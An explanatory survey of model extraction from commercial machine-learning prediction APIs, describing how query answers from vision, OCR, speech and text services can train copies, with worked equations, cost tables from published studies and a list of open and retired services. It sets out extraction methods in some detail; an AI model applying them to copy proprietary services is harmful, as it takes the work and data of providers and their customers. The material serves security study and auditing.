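# Model extraction from cloud machine-learning APIs: commercial vision, OCR, speech and language services

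## Prediction APIs and model extraction

Model extraction means learning a machine-learning model's parameters or behaviour from its responses to queries. It mostly concerns companies that sell a model's responses while keeping the model on their own computers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller firms sell image recognition, document reading, speech recognition and text analysis this way, typically for a fee per query. A customer can save the queries and responses and use them as training data. With enough of this data, the customer can build a model that does much of what the paid service does.

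Customers use the hosted model through a prediction API (application programming interface), which accepts an input and returns the model's output without revealing the model itself. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this *query access* in its glossary and defines it as the ability to send queries to a trained model and obtain its predictions or generations.

### What the customer sees, and who owns the model

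The input may be a photograph, a scanned page, a clip of speech, a sentence, or a row of numbers such as a loan applicant's age and income. For models that sort inputs into classes, *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks the possible outputs by how much they reveal. The least revealing is the label alone, such as "cat". Next come the label with a confidence score, then the few best labels with their scores, then scores for every label. The most revealing are the logits, the raw numbers that a model computes before converting them into probabilities. A label chosen from K classes carries at most log₂K bits (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026, *Extraction meets Distillation*), so a label from a thousand-class image model carries fewer than ten bits. A probability printed to many decimal places can carry several times that.

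Providers hide the model's parameters, its training data and usually its architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers. They sometimes withhold more. In 2016 Google did not disclose which training algorithm its prediction service used, according to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the study that brought extraction to commercial machine-learning platforms.

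Who loses from a copy depends on whose data trained the model. Cloud platforms offer both pre-trained and custom models, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. With a pre-trained service, the provider gathers the data, pays for the training and sells the same model to every customer. If someone copies that model, the provider loses fees and some of the competitive advantage its data gave it. With a custom model, a customer uploads its own labelled examples, such as product photographs with defects marked, and the platform trains and hosts the model. If an outsider copies it, the main loser is the customer who supplied the examples. Some customers also sold access to their custom models, which Google allowed in 2016 at a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

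The owner of a custom model may also have a reason to extract it. A provider may charge little for training and expect to recover the cost from later predictions. Tramèr and colleagues observe that a customer could then train a model on a very large data set, extract it with a small number of queries and stop paying. The provider would be left with the unrecovered training cost.

### Accuracy and fidelity

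The target service is the hosted model that an extractor tries to imitate. The substitute model is the one trained on the target's answers, and the query budget is the number of queries spent. Stealing the model file is a different offence, which *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes as direct model theft. An extractor has no access to the file and so has to judge the copy by its behaviour.

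There are two ways to do that. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the true answer. Fidelity is the share on which the substitute gives the same answer as the target service, right or wrong. Suppose a service tells cats from dogs, and two people have each made a copy. All three models label the same ten images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
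| Truth | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Target service | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | cat | cat |
| Copy A | dog | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | cat | cat |
| Copy B | dog | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |

The target service labels six of ten images correctly. Copy A gives the same answer as the service on nine of the ten, including all four mistakes, so it has 90% fidelity but only 50% accuracy. Copy B is right on nine images but matches the service on only five, so it has 90% accuracy but 50% fidelity. Copy B is a better product than the original, but it predicts the original's answer for a given image only half the time.

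The accuracies of the target and the copy limit how high or low fidelity can be. If the target's accuracy is a and the copy's is b on the same test set, both models are right on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs, so they agree on those. Exactly one of them is right on at least |a − b| of the inputs, so they disagree on those. Fidelity therefore lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. Two models that are each 97% accurate agree at least 94% of the time whether or not one was copied from the other, so high fidelity is weak evidence of close copying when the service is very accurate and stronger evidence when the service is mediocre.

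Older papers may use different terms. Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" for what is called fidelity here, and measure it both on inputs like the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly at random. They also note that a copy may predict the true labels better than its target does while matching the target's predictions poorly, as is the case with copy B.

### How an extraction proceeds, and why anyone would bother

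The extractor chooses a set of inputs, sends them to the target service and records the outputs. The extractor holds back some of these input-output pairs to test fidelity and trains the substitute on the rest until its outputs match the recorded ones. Engineers use the same technique, called distillation, to train a small model of their own on the outputs of a large one.

Choosing the inputs takes most of the skill. Public photographs or texts may work if they resemble what the service normally handles. Other methods generate artificial inputs, or train a rough copy and then query the service on inputs where the copy's predictions are least certain. In the 2016 experiments, this adaptive choice helped a great deal with simple linear models, but with neural networks it gave little benefit over random inputs at the query budgets tested. Fidelity depends heavily on the number of queries, so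 a fidelity figure is of little use without the query budget.

The most obvious motive for extracting a model is to avoid fees. Anyone who expects to need more predictions than the extraction would use has a reason to extract the model first and then run the copy for free. A competitor has more to gain, because it could build a product without paying to collect and label the data. It wants a model that gives correct predictions, since reproducing the service's mistakes has no commercial value.

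An attacker who wants to fool the service can use a copy of its model to find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The attacker can examine the copy without limit on their own computer, including its parameters, and inputs that fool the copy often fool the original too. Even a poor copy of a spam filter may therefore help an attacker evade the original. Tramèr and colleagues cite concurrent work by Papernot and others in which substitutes that agreed with their targets only about 80% of the time were good enough.

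Model extraction can also be used for auditing. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026) describes substitute models built to detect when a cloud service's performance has changed, with an average fidelity of about 95.2%.

### The exact case: logistic regression

For one widely used kind of model the extractor need not settle for imitation. A logistic regression takes d numbers, called features, and returns the probability that the input belongs to a class. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the total z through a curve that squeezes it between 0 and 1:

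z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The curve can be undone. Since 1 − p = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z)), dividing p by 1 − p leaves e^z, and taking logarithms gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

The extractor chose the x's and the service returned p, so the only unknowns in this equation are the d weights and b, and the equation is linear in them. Each query gives one such equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns, provided that no equation follows from the others. With fewer queries, infinitely many models fit the answers.

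Take d = 2, and suppose the service gives these probabilities:

- for the input (0, 0), p = 0.2689, so ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1 and b = −1;
- for (1, 0), p = 0.7311, so w₁ + b = 1 and w₁ = 2;
- for (0, 1), p = 0.1192, so w₂ + b = −2 and w₂ = −1.

The hidden model is z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. For a new input, (2, 1), it gives z = 2 and a probability of 0.8808, which the service would also return. If the three queries had been (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which lie on one line, the third would have added no information, and the weights could not have been determined. Randomly chosen points almost never lie on one line.

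This attack depends on the service returning probabilities. Each probability gives the attacker an equation, while a label gives only an inequality, because it shows just which side of a boundary the input falls on. Tramèr and colleagues compared the two cases on logistic regressions trained on public data sets. With probabilities, they needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the targets on every input tested. With labels alone, their adaptive method needed 827 queries on average to pass 99% agreement.

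The researchers then tried the idea on Amazon's machine-learning service, which at the time used logistic regression for classification and charged $0.0001 per prediction. They targeted only models they had trained in their own accounts, as stand-ins for other customers' models. They informed the affected services in February 2016.

| Data set | Queries | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 278 | 28 | $0.03 |
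| Iris | 644 | 68 | $0.07 |
| Digits | 650 | 70 | $0.07 |
| Adult | 1,485 | 149 | $0.15 |

All four copies matched their targets on 100% of tested inputs. The Digits model has ten classes and 64 features, which gives 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, and one query for each was enough. In the other three cases, Amazon's system first sorted numerical features into bins, so the researchers used some of their queries to find the bin boundaries. On BigML, another platform, they copied one of their own decision trees with 1,150 queries by searching through its branches instead of solving equations.

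These results remain the clearest demonstration that a whole model can be extracted through a prediction API. They hold for small models whose form the extractor knows or can guess, when the API returns precise scores.

### Why deep networks call for imitation

Modern image, speech and language models are deep neural networks, which have many layers of weighted sums with a non-linear step between them. Equation solving is harder even for very small neural networks, because the equations are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with a single hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown parameters. They solved the equations by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in ordinary training, which makes this attack a kind of training too. Gradient descent can settle on a model that fits the answers but isn't the target. With one query per unknown, the extracted model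 agreed with the target on 98.68% of test inputs, and with five per unknown it agreed on 99.96%.

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network behaves like a simple linear model within each of many regions of the input space, and this makes extraction harder because a query reveals something only about the region it lands in. Jagielski and colleagues prove that extracting some two-layer networks of width 3k takes on the order of pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values an input feature can take. For 8-bit pixels and k = 3, that is about 17 million queries. This is a worst case, in which the network is built to confine its behaviour to a tiny part of the input space, and trained networks are usually easier to extract. In any ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit (and its constant) while halving the weights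 out of it also changes no answer, so an extractor that sees only answers can at best recover one of many equivalent networks.

Cryptographers have nonetheless made considerable progress on exact recovery since 2020. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons, assuming a known architecture, raw outputs and 64-bit arithmetic. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption of a known architecture for small convolutional networks, the type most used for images. The networks recovered are still small. In *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) needed about 166 million (2^27.3) queries to attack a version of LeNet-5, a 1998 digit reader. They recovered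 its convolutional layers and 93% of the weights in the next layer. At Amazon's 2016 price, those queries would have cost about $16,600, compared with seven cents for the logistic regression that read digits. If a service returns only labels, the work can grow exponentially with depth, according to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025).

The remaining method, training a copy on the target's answers, scales to large models but doesn't reproduce them exactly. Jagielski and colleagues tested how close it can come, using a small set of clothing images. They trained copies on a target's answers and varied only the random elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images and 60.2% on random noise. Using the target's starting weights and example order raised fidelity on the test images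 only to 93.7%. The target was right on about 90% of the test images, so much of the disagreement probably fell on images that were hard for it to classify. The same researchers reached 97.6% fidelity on photographs of house numbers, where the target was 97.4% accurate, so 93% is not a general ceiling.

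## Listing the services and what their answers reveal

A model trained to copy a cloud service can learn only what the service's answers contain, and those answers can be collected only while the service is on sale. In late 2026, Google, Amazon and Microsoft still charge by the query for image recognition, speech recognition, text analysis and optical character recognition (OCR, which turns pictures of text into text). All three have also been closing parts of these product lines, and some services attacked in extraction studies no longer exist.

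### Which services are open, closing or gone

The table covers the main services of the large providers and a few specialists. The number following "open" is the year of the latest evidence for that label, so entries with older years need checking before anyone relies on them.

| Provider | Service | Task | Pre-trained or custom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Vision | Labels, objects, logos, faces, explicit content, OCR | Pre-trained | Open (2026); celebrity recognition shut down in 2025 |
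| Google | Document AI | OCR, forms, invoices | Both | Open (2025) |
| Google | Speech-to-Text | Transcription | Pre-trained | Open (2025) |
| Google | Natural Language | Sentiment, entities, topics | Pre-trained | Open (2025) |
| Google | AutoML Vision | Image classes chosen by the customer | Custom | Retired 2024 |
| Amazon | Rekognition | Labels, faces, moderation, video | Both | Open (2026); two features closed to new customers |
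| Amazon | Textract | OCR, forms, tables | Both | Open (2025) |
| Amazon | Transcribe | Transcription | Both | Open (2025) |
| Amazon | Comprehend | Sentiment, entities, topics | Both | Open (2026); three features closed to new customers |
| Microsoft | Image Analysis | Labels, objects, captions, OCR | Pre-trained | Retires 25 September 2028 |
| Microsoft | Custom Vision | Image classes chosen by the customer | Custom | Support for existing customers ends 25 September 2028 |
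| Microsoft | Face | Face detection and matching | Pre-trained | Open to approved customers (2025); emotion prediction withdrawn |
| Microsoft | Document Intelligence | OCR, forms, invoices | Both | Open (2025) |
| Microsoft | Speech | Transcription, translation | Both | Open (2025) |
| Microsoft | Language | Sentiment, entities | Both | Open (2025) |
| Face++ | Face and body analysis | Faces, emotion, bodies | Pre-trained | Open (2023) |
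| Clarifai | Image recognition | Labels, moderation | Both | Open (2025) |
| IBM | Visual Recognition | Image labels | Both | Retired 2021 |
| IBM | Speech to Text; Natural Language Understanding | Transcription; sentiment, entities | Both | Open (2025) |
| ABBYY | Vantage | OCR, documents | Both | Open (2025) |
| Mistral | Mistral OCR | OCR | Pre-trained | Open (2025) |
| iFLYTEK, Tencent | Text recognition | Text in photographs | Pre-trained | Open (2022) |
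| Deepgram | Speech-to-text | Transcription | Both | Open (2025) |
| AssemblyAI, Speechmatics | Speech-to-text | Transcription | Pre-trained | Open (2025) |

Amazon has mostly closed features and kept the services themselves. Its cloud division, AWS, closed topic modelling, event detection and prompt safety classification in Comprehend to new customers from 30 April 2026 (AWS, 2026). On the same day, it closed Rekognition's streaming video and bulk image analysis to new customers. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, accounts that had used either feature in the previous 12 months keep their access, and the rest of Rekognition is unaffected. Another Rekognition feature, people pathing, stopped taking new customers in October 2024, and AWS set 31 October 2025 as its last day for existing customers. Closing a feature to new customers keeps out an extractor without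 an account, but an existing customer can keep collecting answers until the feature shuts down.

Google Cloud ended two Vision products, celebrity recognition and OCR On-Prem, on 16 September 2025, a year after announcing the change. OCR On-Prem had let approved customers run Google's text recognition inside their own systems. Google now directs them to its hosted OCR.

Microsoft's range is the hardest to follow because the company has renamed it repeatedly, from Cognitive Services to Azure AI services and then to Foundry Tools. Microsoft asked customers to plan their move away from Image Analysis by 25 September 2026 and will retire it on 25 September 2028. *Computer Vision retires in September* (2026), a post by the consultancy Braintree, gives 13 September 2026 as the end of support for versions 1.0 to 3.1, and September 2028 for versions 3.2 and 4.0. In January 2026 a user of Microsoft's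 help forum, CoreyK-2554 (2026), in *Is Azure Computer Vision v3.2 READ API being retired in 2028?*, could not tell whether the name "Image Analysis" in the retirement notice covered the OCR endpoint of version 3.2, or the containers in which some customers run it. Braintree's dates suggest that the endpoint will be retired with the rest of version 3.2, but they don't show whether the containers will be too.

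Providers have cut back custom image-model services the most. IBM withdrew Visual Recognition, which offered both pre-trained and custom classifiers, in December 2021. Google shut the original AutoML Vision in 2024 after moving custom training to Vertex AI, its general machine-learning platform. Microsoft will fully support Azure Custom Vision for existing customers until 25 September 2028, according to its *What is Custom Vision?*, and recommends the automated training tools in Azure Machine Learning as a replacement. Customers can still train image classifiers with Google or Microsoft, but through a broader platform.

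### What happened to the services that researchers attacked

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues extracted their own custom models from two platforms. One of these, Amazon Machine Learning, no longer accepts new users. They also discussed Google's Prediction API but did not attack it, and Google shut it down in 2018.

Later studies turned to pre-trained services. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023), Liang, Li and colleagues tested facial-emotion recognition from Amazon, Microsoft, Face++ and Google, and sentiment analysis from Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft withdrew its emotion prediction during the study, so the researchers had to leave one of their four face data sets untested against it. Microsoft withdrew the feature because misuse could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Extraction was not among the reasons, so the withdrawal is not evidence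 that Microsoft was defending a model.

The study's inventory lists Microsoft's emotion service as available in HAPI, an archive of answers recorded between 2020 and 2022, but unavailable in the researchers' own 2023 collection. The Microsoft emotion results therefore appear to come from archived answers, and they describe a model that customers can no longer query.

In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023), Zhao, Chen and colleagues attacked recognisers for traffic signs, flowers, content needing moderation and NSFW (sexually explicit) images on Azure and Clarifai. They noted that some providers disclose which architecture they use, and linked to the page for Clarifai's moderation model as an example. Anyone extracting a model whose architecture is disclosed starts with more knowledge than the usual black-box assumption allows.

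### What labels, bands and scores reveal

Even when a service stays open, the form of its answer limits what a copy can learn from each query. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the outputs of a classifier from the bare label up to raw internal numbers. Commercial services stop short of the raw numbers, and Google uses a form that the ranking leaves out. Suppose a customer sends a photograph of someone smiling with raised eyebrows to a service that sorts faces into seven expressions. From least to most informative, the answer might be:

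1. A bare label: "happiness". With seven possible labels it carries at most log₂7, or 2.8 bits.
2. Likelihood bands: "joy likely, surprise possible, sorrow very unlikely, anger very unlikely". Five levels for each of four emotions allow 5⁴ = 625 combinations, which is at most 9.3 bits. Real answers carry less, because a face that scores high on joy rarely scores high on anger.
3. A label with its score: "happiness, 0.82". The copy learns how strongly the model favours its first choice and nothing about the others.
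4. Scores for all classes: "happiness 0.82, surprise 0.14, neutral 0.02, and 0.005 each for sadness, anger, fear and disgust".

Either of the two middle forms can reveal more than the other. In this example, the bands suggest that surprise came second, which the single score doesn't, but the score distinguishes a smile scored at 82% from one scored at 95%, which might fall in the same band. In a task with only two classes, the last two forms give the same information, because a score of 0.9 for "positive" implies 0.1 for "negative".

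The value of the full list comes from the way a copy learns. Liang and colleagues trained theirs by minimising the cross-entropy

−Σ t_c ln p_c

where t_c is the service's score for class c, p_c is the copy's, and the sum runs over all classes. If the service returns only "happiness", the extractor has to set t to 1 for happiness and 0 for the rest, and training pushes the copy towards complete certainty. With all seven scores, training pushes the copy towards 0.82 for happiness and 0.14 for surprise. A single photograph then also teaches the copy how much this smile resembles surprise.

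An extractor who sees only the top score has to guess the others. HAPI keeps only the highest score, so Liang and colleagues divided the remainder equally among the other classes. For the face above, each of the other six would get (1 − 0.82)/6 = 0.03, which is far too low for surprise and six times too high for disgust. Equal shares are the most cautious assumption when nothing else is known, but they lose the differences among the other classes that the full list shows.

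In 2023, the Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ services that Liang and colleagues examined returned exact scores for every class, but the classes differed between providers. Amazon used eight emotion classes, while Microsoft and Face++ used seven. Amazon also used four sentiment classes, including "mixed", while Microsoft used three.

The form of the answer also varies among one provider's services. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019) lists three Alibaba image services. Two returned a label with a confidence score, and the third, a pornography filter, returned a label with a suggestion. Among the Microsoft products that Zhao and colleagues surveyed, celebrity recognition returned several ranked answers and the anomaly detector returned one.

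### Google's bands and ranked labels

For faces, Google Cloud's *Features list* gives likelihood ratings for joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The ratings are "very unlikely", "unlikely", "possible", "likely" and "very likely", with "unknown" for cases without a rating.

Google Cloud's sample analysis of a photograph with three faces shows how little an answer can reveal. The service rates the first face "very likely" joyful and "very unlikely" for the other three emotions. It rates the other two faces "very unlikely" for all four, so their ratings are identical and neither has a best label. Someone copying the emotion model would learn hardly anything from the differences between those two faces.

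The same response describes the geometry of each face in detail. It gives three coordinates for each of 34 points, such as the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, for a total of 102 numbers. It also gives three head angles and a detection confidence, printed as 0.9310801. A single query therefore provides far more information for copying the landmark finder than for copying the emotion model. An assessment of exposure has to consider each feature separately, because one response can be coarse in one field and precise in another.

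The bands obscure the model's confidence, which seemed deliberate to Liang and colleagues. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision V1p3beta1 API* describes them as intended to give clients "highly stable results across model upgrades". A small change in the underlying score usually leaves the band unchanged, so a customer's software keeps working when Google replaces the model.

Google's general image labelling service returns a confidence score and a topicality rating for each label. The scores don't sum to 1, because a street scene can contain a bus, a road and a crowd at once, so one label's score is little help in estimating the others. The service returns ten results unless the customer asks for a different number. Its vocabulary already exceeded 10,000 entities in 2017, according to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, so a default answer omits more than 99.9% of the possible labels. A missing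 label may have scored low, or it may have ranked eleventh. According to the same notes, the topicality field began to hold correct values only with a new model in August 2024. A copy trained on the earlier field would have learned values that Google considered wrong.

### What text positions and speech timings add

OCR and speech services return long answers that contain many labels. The least informative form of OCR output is plain text, such as "TOTAL 18.40" from a photographed receipt. A more informative form adds positions, with "TOTAL" in a box from (112, 840) to (196, 868) and "18.40" in another box to its right. The most informative form in common use also includes a confidence score for each word or character.

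Google's document reader divides its output into pages, blocks, paragraphs, words and symbols, and has returned confidence scores at every level since 2018. Its other OCR mode, meant for sparse text such as road signs, returns scores only if customers request them with a setting that Google added in December 2020.

Word positions help an extractor copy an OCR service because reading a page involves two tasks, finding the text and recognising it. Plain text from a full page doesn't show which marks produced which word. If the service also returns a box around each word, the extractor can cut the page into word-sized images, each labelled with its text, so a page of 400 words yields 400 training examples for recognising text and 400 for finding it. Boxes help most on crowded or crooked images, where finding the text is the hard part, because free software can already locate most words on a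 clean page.

A copy learns some of the service's formatting conventions. Before December 2023, Google's OCR marked the hyphen in a word split across two lines as a type of break. The newer model returns it as a separate character. Two models could recognise every letter on the page correctly and still disagree on each such word, which would lower fidelity without making either of them less accurate.

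In speech recognition, the basic answer is a single transcript, such as "send the parcels on Tuesday". A service may add timings, for instance that "parcels" runs from 0.61 to 1.08 seconds. It may also add alternatives, such as "send the parcel on Tuesday" as a second choice, with or without scores. Timings divide a recording into short labelled clips, much as boxes divide a page, but free alignment tools can produce similar timings from a recording and its transcript. Alternatives are harder to replace, because only the service can provide the transcripts it ranked just below its first choice. Ranked alternatives are therefore more useful than timings for training a copy, and they are most useful when they come with meaningful scores.

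Confidence scores are not always meaningful. Google's speech model Chirp 3 became generally available on 13 October 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text release notes*. It returns a number for each word in the confidence field, but Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription* warns that the value "isn't truly a confidence score". Google Cloud's *Chirp 2*, the documentation for the previous model, gives the same warning and adds that translations have no scores. Word timings in Chirp 3 are optional, and a customer who turns them on to collect training data gets somewhat worse transcripts.

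Ranking answer formats by how much they reveal is less precise across tasks than within one. A page of text or a minute of speech carries far more bits than an image label, but a text reader or speech recogniser also has far more to learn than a classifier with seven classes.

### HAPI: how the answers changed between 2020 and 2022

The services in the table can also change while their names stay the same. The best record of this is *HAPI* ("History of APIs"), which Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) built by sending the same inputs to commercial services in different years. It covers six tasks, with three services for each: spoken commands, sentiment, facial emotion, objects in images, text in photographs, and named entities (people, places and organisations) in text. The researchers queried the services for the first three tasks in the springs of 2020, 2021 and 2022, and those for the other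 three in autumn 2020 and early 2022. The inputs came from public data sets with known correct answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as change.

The dataset's stated size is 1,761,417 records. That is exactly three times the 587,139 inputs in the three tasks with yearly queries, so the total seems to leave out the other tasks and some combinations of service and year. The full design would have produced about seven million answers if every query had succeeded. Nearly half of the stated total comes from one collection of face images.

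Chen and colleagues found performance shifts in more than 60% of the 63 service and data set pairs they studied. Changes in accuracy understate how many answers changed. IBM's accuracy on 2,000 recordings of spoken digits rose from 74.7% to 78.0% between 2020 and 2021, but 20.6% of its answers changed. On the same recordings, Google's accuracy rose from 30.1% to 54.3%, and Microsoft's fell from 82.7% to 81.1% while its average confidence rose by 31.7%.

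A small change in accuracy can hide two large changes that nearly cancel. Amazon's sentiment service, tested on film reviews, shows this well. Liang and colleagues calculated from the HAPI records that 83.2% of its labels stayed the same between 2020 and 2021, and that accuracy fell by 1.08 percentage points. HAPI records only two labels for this task, positive and negative, so every changed answer either corrected a mistake or introduced one. If f is the percentage of reviews corrected and b the percentage newly wrong, then

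f + b = 16.8 and f − b = −1.08

which gives f ≈ 7.9 and b ≈ 8.9. Amazon's update fixed about one review in thirteen and broke about one in eleven. From 2021 to 2022 the labels hardly moved, with 99.41% staying the same.

Because a service can change, a copy's fidelity figure applies only to the service as it was when the figure was measured. A copy that agreed with Amazon's 2020 service on every one of those reviews would have had 83.2% fidelity to the 2021 service. Someone who collected half the answers before the update and half after it would have trained a copy on answers from two different models.

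Google's and Baidu's sentiment labels stayed the same throughout, and the facial-emotion services barely changed. Image tagging changed the most. Everypixel, a smaller tagging company, gave different answers for more than 70% of a large set of everyday photographs, and its accuracy on them fell by over 20 points. The 70% figure is probably high partly because a tagging answer is a set of labels, and losing one label out of five may be enough to count as a change.

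HAPI's records have gaps and inconsistencies. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reused HAPI but left out one speech data set because some recordings appeared twice, with different predictions from the same provider in the same period. It also found no 2022 predictions from Face++ for the largest face collection and used the 2021 ones instead. Chen and colleagues report 64.1% accuracy for Face++ on that collection in all three years, but the released data can't confirm the 2022 figure.

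HAPI also matters to providers because its licence lets anyone use and adapt it. A person can, for example, train a copy of Amazon's sentiment model on its 2021 labels without querying Amazon. The copy would have only top scores to learn from and would imitate a model that is several years old.

### How much notice customers get

Chen and colleagues observe that customers often don't know how an update changes the answers on their own data. Google does, however, announce most Vision upgrades in its release notes. It usually lets customers choose between the old and new models for 90 days before the switch and keeps the old one available for another 90 days afterwards. A new labelling model became the default on 4 December 2020, between HAPI's two rounds of image tagging, so Google had announced at least one of the changes that could explain the differences HAPI recorded.

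The notices rarely include detail about which answers will differ. In October 2021 Google warned that a new OCR model would change the distribution of confidence scores, but the notice didn't give the new distribution. A few changes are specific, such as the one on 19 February 2020, when the service stopped labelling people as "man" or "woman" and began to return "person". Google also upgraded its OCR on 2 May 2022, reverted to the old model by 5 May because of a bug, and upgraded again on 20 May. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* says that the company continually improves its models with the latest research and new training data. An extractor therefore can't assume that the target model will stay the same.

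### General models that do the same work

Multimodal language models, which accept images or sound as well as text, now do most of the tasks in the table. Microsoft names two replacements for Image Analysis. One is its hosted GPT models, and the other is Content Understanding, a managed service that uses generative models to extract chosen fields from images, documents, audio and video. Google is making a similar change in speech, where Chirp 3 is already a generative model built for transcription. Its successor, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, runs through Google's general Gemini interfaces, according to the technology site gmagazine. Google cites word error rates (roughly, the share of words transcribed wrongly) for the new model of 2.6% on recorded files and 4.0% on live speech. Like the older services, it is available only through an API.

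With a general model, the customer chooses the form of the answer, which changes what it reveals. The same model can reply to a photograph of a receipt with one word, a full transcription, a list of prices or an explanation of how it found the total. A copy trained on explanations can learn intermediate steps that labels don't show. If a customer asks for a confidence score, the model writes one as text, and it may not match the probabilities the model computed while writing. Some general APIs can return those probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word), which is closer to the scored alternatives of an older speech service.

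A general model may also describe the same photograph differently on two calls, because many of these models choose their words partly at random, whereas a conventional classifier normally gives an image the same label until its provider updates it. Before measuring how often a copy's answers match a general model's, one therefore has to measure how often the model's own answers to the same input match.

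## Judging image classifiers

Between 2020 and 2023, three studies trained copies of commercial image services on the services' outputs. In the two that reported query costs, no copy took more than $8 in queries. Several of the services have since closed. The studies measured success in different ways, so a higher percentage doesn't always mean a closer copy.

### Querying near the boundary

*CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) copied six image models on five platforms. Two of the models belonged to the providers: the Face++ emotion recogniser and Clarifai's filter for sexually explicit (NSFW) images. The researchers trained the other four themselves on Microsoft, Google and IBM platforms, then attacked them as an outsider would.

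Their idea was to choose queries whose answers reveal most about the boundary between classes. Suppose a service labels a photograph "dark" if its brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below a hidden threshold, and "light" otherwise. Querying the midpoint of the remaining range each time halves the uncertainty, so ten queries locate the threshold to within 1/1,024 of the scale. Ten random queries narrow it only to about 18% of the scale on average. Real photographs vary in thousands of ways at once and the boundary between classes is a complicated surface, so the advantage over random queries is much smaller.

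The copy began as a network that other people had trained on public images. For Face++, that network had been trained to recognise the faces of 2,622 people. The researchers altered photographs slightly until the copy misclassified them, which placed them near the copy's decision boundary, and then sent them to the service. They retrained the copy's last layers on the service's answers and repeated the process with new photographs. FeatureFool, their own method for altering photographs, keeps the pixels close to the original while moving the copy's internal representation of the photograph towards that of a photograph from another class.

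The table gives the accuracy of the copies at the largest budget reported for each target.

| Target | Trained by | Queries | Cost | Copy, random images | Copy, FeatureFool | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ emotion | Face++ | 2,000 | $1.00 | 58.10% | 70.76% | 72.10% |
| Clarifai NSFW | Clarifai | 1,500 | $1.80 | 76.10% | 91.60% | 92.10% |
| Microsoft traffic signs | Researchers | 2,150 | $2.15 | 70.03% | 76.05% | 77.93% |
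| Microsoft flowers | Researchers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 79.22% | 88.14% | 90.69% |
| Google flowers | Researchers | 2,550 | Not given | 60.10% | 88.14% | 89.22% |
| IBM faces | Researchers | 3,320 | Not given | Not given | 83.73% | 84.94% |

A copy of Face++ that cost one dollar came within 1.34 percentage points of the service's accuracy on a test set of 1,010 images. With that many images, each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, so the two models were about equally good on those images.

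The traffic-sign copy made with random photographs reached 70.03%, only six points below the FeatureFool copy. Yu and colleagues write that the advantage of altered images shrinks as the number of queries grows. That holds for traffic signs and Face++ between the middle and largest query counts, but for flowers and NSFW images the advantage kept growing. An older method of altering images, the Carlini–Wagner attack, did slightly better than FeatureFool on Microsoft's flower classifier (89.20%) and on Face++ (71.19%).

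The random baseline was unstable. In the flower experiments, random images gave 79.22% on Microsoft and 60.10% on Google, even though both experiments used the same data, kind of copy and number of queries. As a result, altering the images appears to gain nine points on Microsoft and 28 on Google.

### Training before the first query

A copy can also learn from photographs that no service has labelled. In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023), Zhao and colleagues first trained their copies this way, which takes computing time but no queries. Their most successful method, SimCLR, makes two versions of each photograph by cropping, recolouring or blurring it. It then trains the network to represent the two versions similarly and different photographs differently.

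The researchers then queried the photographs on which the copy was least certain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the copy's probability for class c. With two classes, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 95–5 split has 0.20, so the evenly split photograph would be queried first. After each batch of answers, they retrained the copy and used it to choose the next batch.

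They trained two targets on Microsoft's Azure platform and attacked two of Clarifai's own models, after informing both companies. The figures below are fidelity.

| Target | Queries | Cost | Random images | SimCLR and uncertain images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure traffic signs | 4,000 | $8.00 | 41.84% | 46.55% |
| Azure flowers | 1,500 | $3.00 | 22.35% | 50.00% |
| Clarifai moderation | 960 | $1.15 | 79.74% | 85.10% |
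| Clarifai NSFW | 1,080 | $1.30 | 50.25% | 91.50% |

Fidelity to Clarifai's NSFW filter reached 95.1% with 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. This is the strongest result in the study because Clarifai trained the filter on data the researchers never saw.

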